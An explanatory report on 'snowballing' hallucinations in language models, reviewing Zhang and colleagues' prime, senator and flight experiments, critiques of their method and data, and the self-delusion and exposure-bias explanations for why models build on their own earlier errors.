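# Snowballing errors: how language models build on their own earlier mistakes

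## What a snowballed error is

A snowballed error is a false claim that a language model makes to support its own earlier false claim, and that the same model rejects when asked about it separately. The standard example comes from OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. Asked whether 9677 is a prime number, GPT-4 said no and gave as its reason that 13 × 745 = 9677. Both statements are false, since 9677 is prime and 13 × 745 is 9685. Yet when researchers asked GPT-4 in a separate session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly said no.

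The example comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024), which found the same pattern in questions about prime numbers, US senators and airline routes. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination and attributed to a gap in the model's knowledge. That explanation fits the factorization badly, because GPT-4 could reject 13 as a factor. Zhang and colleagues proposed that GPT-4 wrote the false factorization because it was consistent with the false answer before it.

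### One token at a time

A language model predicts how a text continues. It predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. The model reads the text so far, called its context, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program then picks one, often by a weighted random draw.

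The textbook's illustration starts from the context "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Suppose the program draws "all". It adds this word to the end of the context, and the model computes new probabilities for the six-word text, with "the" now at 0.77. The program adds "the" and repeats these steps until the reply ends. Nearly all chat models in common use generate text this way, and Jurafsky and Martin say the models' contexts can be hundreds of thousands of words long or more.

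In symbols, if x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … y_T are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

P(y₁ … y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1}).

In each factor, everything to the right of the vertical bar is context. The context always includes the prompt, and from the second factor on, it also includes what the model has already written. When a model predicts the next token from text that includes its own earlier output, this is called self-conditioning.

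Once the reply has denied that 9677 is prime, the context holds the question and the denial, and the likely continuation is a reason for the denial. No true reason exists, because 9677 is prime, so any factorization GPT-4 wrote at this point had to be false. The procedure also has no step that deletes a token. A model can still write later that its first answer was wrong, and Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do this in a small number of cases, but the wrong answer stays in the context beside the correction.

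### The turns of a chat

A chat looks like an exchange between two parties. The user's messages are the user turns and the model's replies are the assistant turns; often a system message with standing instructions comes first. Underneath, the model still continues a single sequence of tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for people who program with chat models, software converts the list of messages into one text, usually with special markers that show where each speaker begins. The markers are a convention. Two chat models that both descend from the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different ones. To obtain a reply, the software adds whatever marker opens an assistant turn and lets the model carry on from there. (Without that marker some models carry on with the user's message instead.)

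A model therefore has no memory of a conversation apart from its text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the basic form of the company's service, in which the developer sends the full history again with every request. The developer may write the assistant turns in that history instead of using the model's own.

A new session is a context that lacks the earlier reply, so researchers can use one to ask the model about a claim from that reply without the text that originally surrounded it. Researchers can also place a mistake either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had made it (an internal error), or word for word in the user's message (an external error).

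### Missing knowledge, propagation and snowballing

An ordinary hallucination can occur when a model lacks a fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. The context contained nothing false beforehand, and the model could not have worked out the date from a rule. Kalai and colleagues show that such facts put a lower limit on the error rate. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

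A propagated error is any later mistake that an earlier one causes. For example, a chat model cites a wrong reference in its first reply, the user asks a follow-up question, and the model repeats the wrong reference in its second reply. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with several turns, includes a count of these repeats. The term applies whether or not the model could have recognized the mistake. A count of repeated references cannot show whether it could, because nobody has asked the model about each reference in a new session.

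GPT-4's factorization of 9677 meets both conditions of a snowballed error in the strict sense. It supported an earlier false claim, that 9677 is not prime, and GPT-4 rejected the factorization in a new session that did not include its earlier answer. Researchers had already described errors that lead to further errors in machine translation and in longer texts. Zhang and colleagues added evidence that the model itself could identify the later errors.

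The second condition excludes some cases that look just like the prime number example. When asked whether any senator from North Carolina had attended Dartmouth College, GPT-4 answered yes and named Willis Smith. Smith did represent North Carolina, from 1950 to 1953, but he never attended Dartmouth. When the researchers asked about him in a new session, GPT-4 again claimed that he had, and gave 1917 as his graduation year. Zhang and colleagues do not count this as snowballing. Since the model makes the same mistake without first answering "yes", the "yes" may have played no part in it.

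Zhang and colleagues use this rule to define the snowball rate, the percentage of a model's incorrect claims that it can recognize as incorrect. For GPT-4 it was 87%. The rate is a share of the false claims, not of all answers, so a model that made two false claims in a thousand answers and recognized both would have a snowball rate of 100%.

Passing the test is also weaker evidence in some cases than in others. For a prime such as 9677, the right answer to every question about a possible factor between 1 and the number itself is "no", so a model that always answered "no" would pass without doing any arithmetic. The evidence is stronger when the model supplies the fact it had earlier got wrong. GPT-4 first wrote that another senator had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked again, it correctly named Bowdoin College. Even then, the test shows only what the model writes in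 reply to a direct question, not that the same information was active in the model while it wrote the original explanation, and the 2023 version of the paper sensibly puts "know" in quotation marks.

### The wide sense of "snowball"

The snowball metaphor fits any error that grows, and many researchers use it that broadly, without testing whether the model can recognize its error. They also measure quite different things.

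Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measures how much more likely a claim in a long answer is to be unsupported when the claim just before it was also unsupported. The measure is the ratio P(U | U) / P(U | S), where U is an unsupported claim and S is a supported one. A ratio of 1 would mean that the previous claim makes no difference. Across the smaller models of the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.71. Some of this effect could come from the topic, since a model that has little information about a person will make several false claims about that person in any order. Chakrabarti tried to allow for this by looking only at answers that contained both kinds of claim, and the ratio stayed above 1. This makes it plausible that errors propagate, but it doesn't show how many of the later claims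 the model would have rejected in a new session.

The definition in *MM-Snowball* (2026), a study of models that hold conversations about images, is that the expected size of the error is larger at each turn than at the turn before:

E[‖ε_{k+1}‖] > E[‖ε_k‖],

where ε_k is the error in meaning at turn k. Nothing in this inequality refers to recognition, and on its face it does not even require that one error cause the next. A conversation whose questions got steadily harder could satisfy it as well.

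In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), errors pass along a chain of agents, programs in which a language model does one part of a task and hands its result to the next. A false figure that a reader could check against a reference value at the first stage is part of an approved conclusion by the fourth. GPT-4o's rate of detecting the errors fell by 21.1 percentage points over the four stages. The errors thus become harder to recognize along the chain, which is nearly the reverse of the strict sense, where the model can readily reject the later claim.

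*Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images* (2025) also uses the word, for models that interpret a series of video frames. Disturbing the first tenth of the frames raised the rate of false descriptions more than disturbing any later part did. However, the experiment altered the frames and not the model's earlier statements, so it is an inference that the model made an early false claim.

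None of these uses is wrong, but they support different conclusions about remedies. If a model rejects a claim as soon as someone asks about it in a new session, asking is a promising way to catch the error. When errors grow over a conversation or a chain of agents, asking may not work, because the model may lack the fact or the evidence needed to check it may have dropped out of the text. This report uses "snowballed error" only in the strict sense and "propagated error" for the wide one, and notes which of them each study measured.

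### Answering first and reasoning first

In its reply about 9677, GPT-4 gave its answer before its reason. This is an initial commitment, meaning that the model states its answer before working it out, as in any reply that opens with Yes or No. People often answer in that order too, but they have usually done some thinking before speaking, whereas GPT-4 had written nothing when it chose its answer.

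The alternative is a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In 2023, users could often get one by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. The steps enter the context like any other tokens, so the answer now comes after the written reasoning and depends on it.

Developers have since built this into the models. They train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outcomes), to write a long chain of thought before answering. Many chat programs keep this text separate from the reply, and Hugging Face describes a message format with its own field for it. According to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, such models have become more common and have improved results in mathematics. The GPT-4 of spring 2023 was not a reasoning model,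 and its tendency to answer first is characteristic of that generation of models.

The model still conditions on its own earlier output after this change. To check by hand whether 9677 is prime, it could divide 9677 by each of the 25 primes up to 97, the largest prime whose square is below 9677. If it writes out every division correctly, those divisions support its Yes. But if it mistakenly writes that 13 divides 9677, that false factor is in the context when it writes the next line, just as the false answer was for GPT-4.

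## Experiments with primes, senators and flights

Zhang, Press, Merrill, Liu and Smith chose questions for which a model would often give a wrong answer in its first word and then have to defend that answer with a claim that is easy to check. Their 2023 preprint covered two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the version in the 2024 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, they added Meta's open model Llama-2-70B-chat, harder questions, and a second run of the OpenAI models in March 2024, almost a year after the first.

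### What makes an error likely to snowball

The researchers predicted snowballed errors whenever a model commits to an answer at the start and the question takes more steps to answer than the model can carry out while producing a single token.

GPT-4 committed to an answer by opening with Yes or No in 95.67% of its replies, and GPT-3.5 did so in 98.40%. In the remaining replies, the models often revealed their answer within a few words, for example by starting to say there was no record of such a senator.

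The other condition rests on a theorem about transformers, the usual kind of language model. A transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, no matter how hard the question is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in one generation step. Roughly, these are the problems that many simple units can solve side by side in a fixed number of rounds, however large the input grows. Working out whether a series of flights connects two cities does not seem to be in TC⁰, because each step of the search depends on the one before. If it were, every problem that a computer can solve with very little working memory would be too, which most theorists think unlikely.

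Zhang and colleagues also apply the argument to prime numbers, but it is looser there. They cite the proof that a reasonably fast algorithm for testing primality exists, which puts an upper limit on the problem's difficulty but not a lower one. They add that primality could be in TC⁰ only if a computer could also test it with very little memory. That would be surprising, but nobody has ruled it out.

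The theorem also describes what happens as inputs grow, and according to a footnote in the paper, it holds only for numbers or flight maps above a certain size. For inputs of a fixed size, a large enough model could in principle produce the right answer in one step. So only an experiment can show whether GPT-4 can handle a four-digit number in one step.

### Three sets of 500 questions

For the prime set, the researchers randomly chose 500 primes between 1,000 and 20,000 and asked whether each one was prime. The correct answer was always Yes.

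The senator questions asked whether a given state had ever had a US senator who attended a given college. The researchers paired the states with twelve well-known colleges, none of them among the ten most commonly attended by members of Congress. They then removed by hand every pair for which such a senator existed, so the right answer was always No. They make their formal argument about sequential problems only for primes and flights, so the only difficulty in this set is searching one's memory for a state's senators.

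Each flight question listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities named by letters and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another. The map had the same shape every time, with the letters reshuffled. In one example, flights go from B to F and M, from F to K and D, and from M to J and I. A second group of cities has the same pattern, starting from N, and no flight joins the two groups. The question always asked for a route from the starting city of one group to an end point of the other, so the right answer was again No.

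The printed question, whether a route leads from B to E, takes two look-ups to answer. The only flight into E leaves from H, and the only flight into H leaves from N, where no flight arrives. The second look-up depends on the first, but the theorem does not apply to a map this small. If GPT-4 fails here, the cause is a limit of GPT-4 in particular, not a proven limit of all transformers.

Every question in a set has the same correct answer so that wrong answers come with specific claims the researchers can check. A model that wrongly calls a number composite has to name factors, while one that wrongly calls a number prime can just write that the number has no factors.

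### How the recognition test worked

The researchers asked the model each question without giving it examples and always took the most probable next token. They scored each reply by its opening Yes or No, and read the reply themselves if it began any other way. Whenever a model answered wrongly, it also gave a justification.

The researchers then isolated the false claim. For primes and senators, they showed the reply to GPT-3.5 and asked it to list the factors or name the senator. It did this correctly in all 30 replies that they checked by hand. For flights, they did the extraction themselves. Finally, they opened a new session and asked the original model about the claim alone.

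For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9791 is 13 × 751, which is actually 9763. In new sessions, the researchers asked whether 9791 is divisible by 13 and whether it is divisible by 751, and GPT-4 answered no both times. In a flight question, it gave a route of five flights from F to I. Four were on the list, but GPT-4 had made up the fifth, from K to G, which connected two otherwise separate groups of cities. When asked in a new session whether K to G was a valid flight, and given the list again, GPT-4 said no. The flight test therefore mostly measures whether the model can read a list correctly, not what it remembers.

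The senator test was less exact. In a new session, GPT-4 corrected the college of Senator John P. Hale of New Hampshire to Bowdoin, but its first reply had already said that Hale graduated from Bowdoin in 1827 and later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School. The recognition question asked about his alma mater, not the law school, so GPT-4's "no" doesn't strictly contradict the first reply. The example still shows GPT-4 adding a false detail to fit its opening "Yes", but it is weaker evidence that the model could have rejected that detail.

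### Results

The table shows the share of the 500 questions that each model answered wrongly and, below it, the share of those wrong answers for which the model rejected its own supporting claim in a new session.

| Model | Measure | Flights | Primes | Senators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, spring 2023 | wrong answers | 82.0% | 67.8% | 30.6% | 60.1% |
| | false claims recognized | 96.6% | 36.9% | 68.6% | 67.4% |
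| GPT-4, spring 2023 | wrong answers | 88.4% | 74.8% | 87.0% | 83.4% |
| | false claims recognized | 94.3% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 87.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | wrong answers | 97.4% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 66.7% |
| | false claims recognized | 97.3% | 86.7% | 97.0% | 93.7% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | wrong answers | 97.0% | 94.6% | 74.2% | 88.6% |
| | false claims recognized | 95.7% | 99.4% | 77.1% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | wrong answers | 76.2% | 98.8% | 52.6% | 75.9% |
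| | false claims recognized | 93.4% | 96.8% | 90.1% | 93.4% |

GPT-3.5's result on primes is a large exception to the averages of 67%, 87% and 94% in the paper's abstract. The model rejected the false factors in only 125 of 339 cases. In the other 214, it wrongly confirmed in a new session that the number was divisible by the factor. Those are ordinary arithmetic errors and don't count as snowballed under the strict definition.

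In 2023, GPT-4 did about as badly on the senator questions as on the flight questions, although the theorem covers only the flight problem. The pattern of errors therefore does not particularly support the complexity argument. It fits a simpler explanation, that the models could not work out any of these answers within their first token and so guessed.

Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. For GPT-3.5's senator questions in 2023, the paper reports 98 recognized claims out of 153 and gives this as 68.6%, but 98 out of 153 is 64.1%. The model's average would then be about 66%, which changes little. The March 2024 rerun has a larger discrepancy, with one appendix table listing 371 GPT-3.5 mistakes on senators and another listing 471. With 371 mistakes, the 363 recognized claims would be 98% instead of the printed 77.1%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rerun still supports their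 findings, and it does with either count.

The models had changed a lot between the two runs. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes on senators and flights but called 494 of the 500 primes composite. GPT-3.5 got worse on all three sets. OpenAI was updating both models throughout, as the researchers warned, so each error rate applies only to the model as it was on the date of the test.

### Remedies that failed

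If the errors start with the first token, choosing tokens differently might avoid them. In the main experiment, the models always chose the most probable token. They can instead draw tokens at random, and raising a setting called the temperature makes them pick less probable tokens more often. At temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, GPT-4's average error rate was 82.5% and 81.7%, compared with 83.4% in the main experiment. The other two models' error rates also changed little. The researchers did not test methods that discard improbable tokens before the draw, because they reasoned that these could only make an immediate Yes or No more likely.

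Beam search keeps several candidate replies going at once and returns the one with the highest overall probability. In theory, a reply that opened with the right answer could overtake one that opened with the wrong answer and needed an improbable explanation. The researchers could test this only on Llama-2-70B-chat, because OpenAI's service did not offer beam search, and they kept 10 candidates. Errors on primes fell from 49.6% to 35.2%, while errors on senators rose from 53.0% to 73.0%. The average error rate stayed at 66.7%. The flight figures may be unreliable because the appendix prints the same numbers for beam search as for a temperature of 0.6, including the count of recognized claims, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

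A more direct approach is to make the model continue from each of several different first tokens. According to *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of how the first token affects factual recall, Wang and Zhou found in 2024 that this uncovers lines of reasoning that a model misses when it always takes the most probable token. The 10 beams may not have explored these alternatives, because beam search can keep candidates that all start with the same token.

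The researchers had more success when they added "Let's think step by step" to the question, as the second table shows. The last row for each GPT model gives the results on composite questions, which each combine three of the original problems.

| Model | Questions and prompt | Flights wrong | Primes wrong | Senators wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | simple, direct | 82.0% | 67.8% | 30.6% | 60.1% |
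| | simple, step by step | 27.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| | composite, step by step | 98.2% | 42.8% | 39.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4 | simple, direct | 88.4% | 74.8% | 87.0% | 83.4% |
| | simple, step by step | 4.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| | composite, step by step | 40.0% | 70.4% | 60.2% | 56.9% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | simple, direct | 97.4% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 66.7% |
| | simple, step by step | 87.2% | 73.4% | 40.0% | 66.9% |

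On the simple questions, the prompt nearly eliminated snowballed errors for GPT-4, cutting them from 1,086 to 55 across all 1,500 questions. For GPT-3.5 they fell from 619 to 123. The paper still counts the prompt among the approaches that failed, partly because GPT-4 recognized 95% of its few remaining false claims as false. One of GPT-3.5's remaining errors began in the middle of its reasoning. The model wrote that three flights left a certain city when there were only two, and then based its next step on the nonexistent flight.

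Llama-2-70B-chat did not benefit from the prompt overall, and it did worse on primes. Even with the prompt, the GPT models got over half of the composite questions wrong on average, though GPT-3.5 got most of those about primes and senators right, and GPT-4 got most of those about flights right. Zhang and colleagues read the failed replies and found that the models were again committing to an answer before working it out.

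The composite questions have a few faults. One type asks which of three states have had a senator from a certain university, but the answer is always none, so the wording invites a false claim. The sample question about primes asks whether any of 2171, 2843 and 1289 is not prime. The researchers describe all the numbers as primes, but 2171 is 13 × 167. If that question is in the set, a model that correctly answered yes would have been marked wrong.

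Worked examples in the prompt could show a model how to reason before answering, but whoever writes them needs to know in advance what kind of reasoning the question requires. The researchers therefore proposed training models on texts in which a writer makes a mistake and then takes it back.

### The same right answer 500 times

A model that answers No out of habit gets every prime question wrong without attempting any arithmetic. No is still the best guess for a model that cannot do the divisions before its first word, because only about 11% of the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, and even among those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, only about 41% are.

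A dispute about GPT-4 in the summer of 2023 showed how misleading a test of this kind can be. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's models. Its primality test at first included only primes. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 had labeled 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June.

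Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a test without composite numbers cannot show whether a model is doing arithmetic or guessing. They gave the same models 500 composite numbers in the same range, each a product of two primes and none with a factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these prime as well, and the June version called almost everything composite. In their view, GPT-4 had only switched its usual answer from prime to composite.

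The current version of Chen and colleagues' paper uses the 500 primes from the snowballing study and 500 composite numbers. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, accuracy was not far from the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, and GPT-3.5 scored 50.5% and 60.4%. The error rates for primes in the first table therefore seem to reflect which way each model guessed. GPT-4's 98.8% error rate in March 2024 probably reflects a very strong tendency to answer No, and the same model might have looked nearly perfect on composite numbers.

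The objection also applies to step-by-step reasoning, the apparent cure. When asked to reason this way, the March version of GPT-4 listed the primes to try, but in many cases it did none of the divisions before declaring that no prime on the list divided the number. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of 19997. Since every number in the snowballing study's set is prime, a model that did this would score almost perfectly. Some of GPT-4's improvement on primes, from 74.8% wrong to 7.4%, may therefore come from a switch from guessing No to guessing Yes. With reasoning, the March version did reach 84.0% accuracy on Chen and colleagues' mixed set, but more than half of the composite numbers in that range are even and so easy to identify as composite.

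However, one habit can't explain the results on all three sets. Always answering No would have given perfect scores on senators and flights, where GPT-4 wrongly answered Yes in 87.0% and 88.4% of cases. GPT-4 would need a different habit for each kind of question, which is quite possible, since asking whether there was ever such a senator may well suggest that there was. Testing this would require senator and flight questions whose true answer is Yes, and the study has none.

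Snowballing can still happen when a model's first word is a habit. The prediction was that a model would commit to an answer before it could work it out, and answering by habit is one way of doing so. The model then writes 13 × 751 to support its No, and that factorization is false whether or not the No was habitual. The fixed answers therefore undermine the error rates as measures of ability, but they weaken less the finding that models back up wrong answers with claims they will reject in a new session.

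### A recognition test without true claims

The same weakness affects the recognition test, where it matters more. A model that always answered No would have passed on nearly all the claims in the three sets, as it would have on the factors of 9677.

To guard against this, the researchers could have mixed in true claims, for instance by asking whether a composite number is divisible by one of its real factors, but they report no such control. The closest is the senator test, where the first of the two questions asked whether the senator had represented the state. GPT-4 correctly said that Hale had represented New Hampshire and that Willis Smith had represented North Carolina. But these are two printed examples, and the paper gives no rate for how often the models confirmed true claims.

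In 2023, GPT-3.5 accepted most of its false factors, so it was clearly not answering No to everything. By March 2024 it rejected 99.4% of them, but it also denied that 94.6% of the primes were prime. Better division might explain the first figure, but a new habit of answering No to short questions about numbers would explain both. GPT-4's results on primes in 2024 (98.8% wrong answers, 96.8% of false claims recognized) raise the same doubt.

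The flight results are more convincing than the prime results. The models kept answering Yes to the main question and No to the question about the invented flight, with the same list of flights in the prompt both times. GPT-4 did this in 417 of 442 cases in 2023. A general tendency to say No cannot explain that, though a tendency to say Yes to "is there a series of flights" and No to "is this flight valid" still could. The senator results fall in between, since the model sometimes supplies the right college unprompted.

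### Whether the first word causes the false claim

The researchers attribute the model's consistency with its first answer to exposure bias, where a model learns from other people's correct text but then continues its own, possibly wrong, text. But they only observed that a false claim follows a wrong first word. They never wrote the first word themselves. With Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model, they could have started a reply about 9677 with "Yes" and looked at the explanation that followed, or started a reply with "No" in cases where the model would have answered correctly.

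The step-by-step prompt comes closest to such an intervention because it puts the reasoning before the answer, and it sharply reduced the GPT models' false claims. But it also made the replies longer and may have changed GPT-4's usual guess, so the order of reasoning and answer wasn't the only difference.

Other work shows that a model can still reason its way to the right answer after a wrong first word. Chen and colleagues found that in March 2023, GPT-3.5 tended to open with "No" and then go through the steps, even when the prompt asked for reasoning. Asked whether 17077 is prime, it began with "No" but correctly concluded that it is. In a snowballed error, the explanation would have defended the wrong answer. This pattern may also explain why the two studies disagree so much about GPT-3.5. The snowballing study read the step-by-step replies by hand and found the model wrong on only 2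 of 500 primes, whereas Chen and colleagues scored the opening answer and measured 49.6% accuracy on their mixed set. The two studies also worded their prompts differently.

A later experiment did change the first token directly, though on a different kind of question. *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode* (2026), which shares its main title with the recall study above, examined factual questions that models had answered wrongly. The researchers altered the model's computation at the first step so that the reply would open with the first token of the right answer. This worked in 82.7% to 92.5% of the failures, and the whole answer then came out right in 30.5% to 38.0% of them. As a control for the Qwen3 models, they only filtered which first tokens were permitted, and that gave fully correct answers in 1.5% to 5.0% of cases. So the first token can decide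 the outcome in roughly a third of such failures, and in the others the model goes wrong further on. The answers were names and facts with no justification after them, so the result is only suggestive for yes/no questions.

The question itself can also shape the false claim. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), which traces false statements back to specific parts of the prompt, examines a model that denied that 10463 is prime and gave 103 × 101 as its factorization. (The product is 10403, and 10463 is prime.) The researchers identified the digit groups 104 and 63, together with the word "prime", as the trigger. When they put the same number in odd new contexts, such as an invented telephone number ending in 10463, the model again denied that the number was prime and again offered 103 as a factor. The "No" may explain why the model gives a factorization at all, while the digits explain which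 one it gives. The test can't fully separate the two influences, because the replies shown all contained the "No" as well.

### Later uses of the same questions

The closest thing to an independent replication is part of a larger benchmark, *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 models from 2023 and 2024 on all three question sets. Its prompts told the models to answer yes or no first, then give the factorization, the senator or the route. The original study had relied on the models to answer first without being told to.

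Their score is the average share of a reply's checked claims that are false. Across all 1,500 questions it was 0.86 for GPT-4, 0.83 for GPT-3.5 and 0.87 for Llama-3-70B, a newer model than any in the original study. Larger models did not do better. The Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters scored 0.57 and 0.58, and the one with 70 billion scored 0.84. The small RedPajama-3B had the lowest score, 0.39, although it was among the weaker models on other tasks. One might expect a weak model to do best on a test that depends so much on which way a model guesses.

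Ravichander and colleagues also wrote 1,014 new questions whose correct answers vary, so a model can't get them all right or all wrong by always giving the same answer. In a typical one, the model must say how many planets start with the letter m and then list them. GPT-4 still scored 0.63 and Llama-3-70B 0.69. Answering first seems to cause errors, or at least accompanies them, even when the questions have many different answers.

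They did not ask the models about their claims in a new session, so none of these errors counts as snowballed in the strict sense. But they did search for the correct facts in C4, a large collection of web text that they used as a stand-in for the models' actual training data. C4 commonly contained the right college for senators to whom Llama models had assigned the wrong one, so the models had probably seen the fact. This is consistent with their being able to produce it when asked directly, but it does not prove that they had learned it.

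*SCE* (2025), which describes a way of combining the answers of several models, reuses the prime and senator questions but supplies the wrong answers itself, in fixed sentences such as a denial that the number is prime. These answers are useful for testing a detector of false statements, but they do not show whether newer models still make such errors.

Nobody seems to have published the full experiment, including the recognition test, for a model released in 2025 or 2026. A reasoning model can do its divisions before it writes Yes or No, so the original questions would no longer test initial commitment unless researchers switched off the reasoning or made the questions much harder. They would also need to add composite numbers, senators who did attend the college, and routes that do exist to the question sets, and true claims to the recognition test.

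## Why a model's own words act on it as evidence

GPT-4 gave a false answer about 9677 and supported it with a factorization that it rejected in a new session. The false answer therefore probably influenced the factorization, and there are several explanations of how. These explanations imply different remedies and differ on which mistakes should do the most harm.

### A guess that looks like testimony

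Suppose that half of the numbers people write about are composite, and that the people who write about them are right 95% of the time. (The figures in this example are invented.) Someone who reads "No, it is not prime" should then think the number is composite with a probability of 95%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(composite | "No") = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

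If the author also states a factorization and the reader gives it equal weight, the probability rises to 99.7%. Each statement multiplies the odds by 19, and 19 × 19 makes the odds 361 to 1. This somewhat overstates the factorization's weight as evidence, since an author who is wrong about the number will often be wrong about its factors too.

The author's "No" is evidence because something about the number led the author to write it. Perhaps the author did the division or looked the number up. A model that opens with Yes or No, and cannot do the divisions before its first token, has done neither. If it chose "No" by chance, the probability that "No" is correct is still 50%.

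The same holds when the model has some evidence to go on. Suppose the number's last digits make it 70% likely to be composite, and the model then happens to sample "No". The word adds no information about the number, so the model's estimate should stay at 70%. If the model treats the word as an author's statement, its estimate rises to 98%.

But the model learned to predict text written by people who had reasons for what they said, and nothing in the context marks this "No" as a guess. A good predictor of human writing will continue as a person who knew the answer would, often by naming a factor.

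Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this mistake self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*, a DeepMind report. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose without that knowledge, so it picks a box at random. Because the opened box held the prize in every record, the model computes that its own box holds the prize with probability 1, when the correct probability is 1/2. They propose treating the model's own choices as interventions, which can affect what happens later but provide no evidence about what was already the case. In symbols, P(θ | a) = 1 but P(θ | do(a)) = 1/2, where θ means that the prize is in the chosen box, a is the choice, and do(a) means that the model itself made it. If the model can see where the prize is,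 as the expert could, the two probabilities agree and the delusion disappears.

This explanation fits the recognition test well, because a new session removes the model's reply, including the wrong answer it was treating as evidence. It also implies that a better predictor of human text would not necessarily snowball less. Inferring "composite" from "No" is correct when a human wrote the "No", and the model's only mistake is to make the same inference from its own words. Training a model on its own output should help, because the words in that output don't have an author's reasons behind them.

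*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a small experiment of this kind. An agent has to set a row of switches to match a padlock's secret code. It learns from recorded games by experts who know the code and get it right the first time. In the simplified version the paper illustrates, the first three switches always have the same setting and the last two vary at random. The agent sets the first three correctly, guesses the others, and carries on as if the padlock had opened. Fine-tuning the model on its own games reduced these delusions, presumably because its guesses in those games often failed to match the code. However, the game is very different from answering questions in English, and more practice on its own output might also help a model for other reasons.

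A model should not disregard what it has written, either. When it works through a long division, each line records a calculation it may not have been able to do within a single token, so it is right to rely on that line when writing the next. The 50% figure applies only to a word the model wrote without working anything out, but a guessed "No" and a calculated "No" appear in the context as the same token.

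### Contexts unlike the training text

Zhang and colleagues attributed the models' consistency to exposure bias, which is a different problem. During ordinary training, the model predicts each token of a human-written text from the true tokens before it, even if it predicted some of those wrongly. This is called teacher forcing. When the model generates text, its mistakes stay in the context, which may come to look unlike anything in its training. The model may then predict less well and make another mistake, which moves the context further from familiar text.

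Exposure bias does harm because the context is unfamiliar to the model, and self-delusion because the model trusts its own guesses as evidence. Garbled text should therefore do the most damage if exposure bias is the main cause, while fluent, plausible falsehoods should do the most if self-delusion is. A sentence such as "No, it is not prime" is of the second kind, since it is ordinary text even when it is false.

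Some of the best evidence for exposure bias comes from machine translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English model on medical texts and tested it on computing and legal texts, the Koran, and film subtitles. Between 33% and 35% of these translations were hallucinations, compared with 1% to 2% for medical texts. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent English but had nothing to do with the German. The model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it", and a verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines."

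Wang and Sennrich then measured the probability that the model gave to each word of a correct translation and to each word of a random medical sentence of the same length. The model clearly preferred the correct translation for only the first few words. After that, it gave the two kinds of sentence similar probabilities, so it would hardly penalize a translation that started wrongly for continuing that way. By then, the model seems to have relied more on the preceding English than on the German source.

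The same pattern may explain why keeping more candidates in a beam search can increase errors. A program that keeps 50 candidates is more likely to retain one with a bad opening through the early steps, and that candidate's later words can then score well enough for the program to choose it. In one version of the translation model, hallucinations rose from 28% with one candidate to 37% with 50. This may also be why beam search raised Llama-2-70B-chat's error rate on the senator questions, although the two tasks are otherwise very different.

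To reduce hallucinations, Wang and Sennrich used minimum risk training, in which the model produces several translations and the training rewards it for the quality of each complete sentence. Because the model learns from its own translations, this avoids the mismatch between training and use. On text outside medicine, the hallucination rate fell from 35% to 29% in one version of the model and from 33% to 26% in the other, so most of the hallucinations remained. Some of the improvement may have little to do with exposure bias, because the method also rewards better translation generally. But a different change to the training improved the quality score more and had little effect on hallucinations, which suggests that the effect of training on the model's own output was fairly specific.

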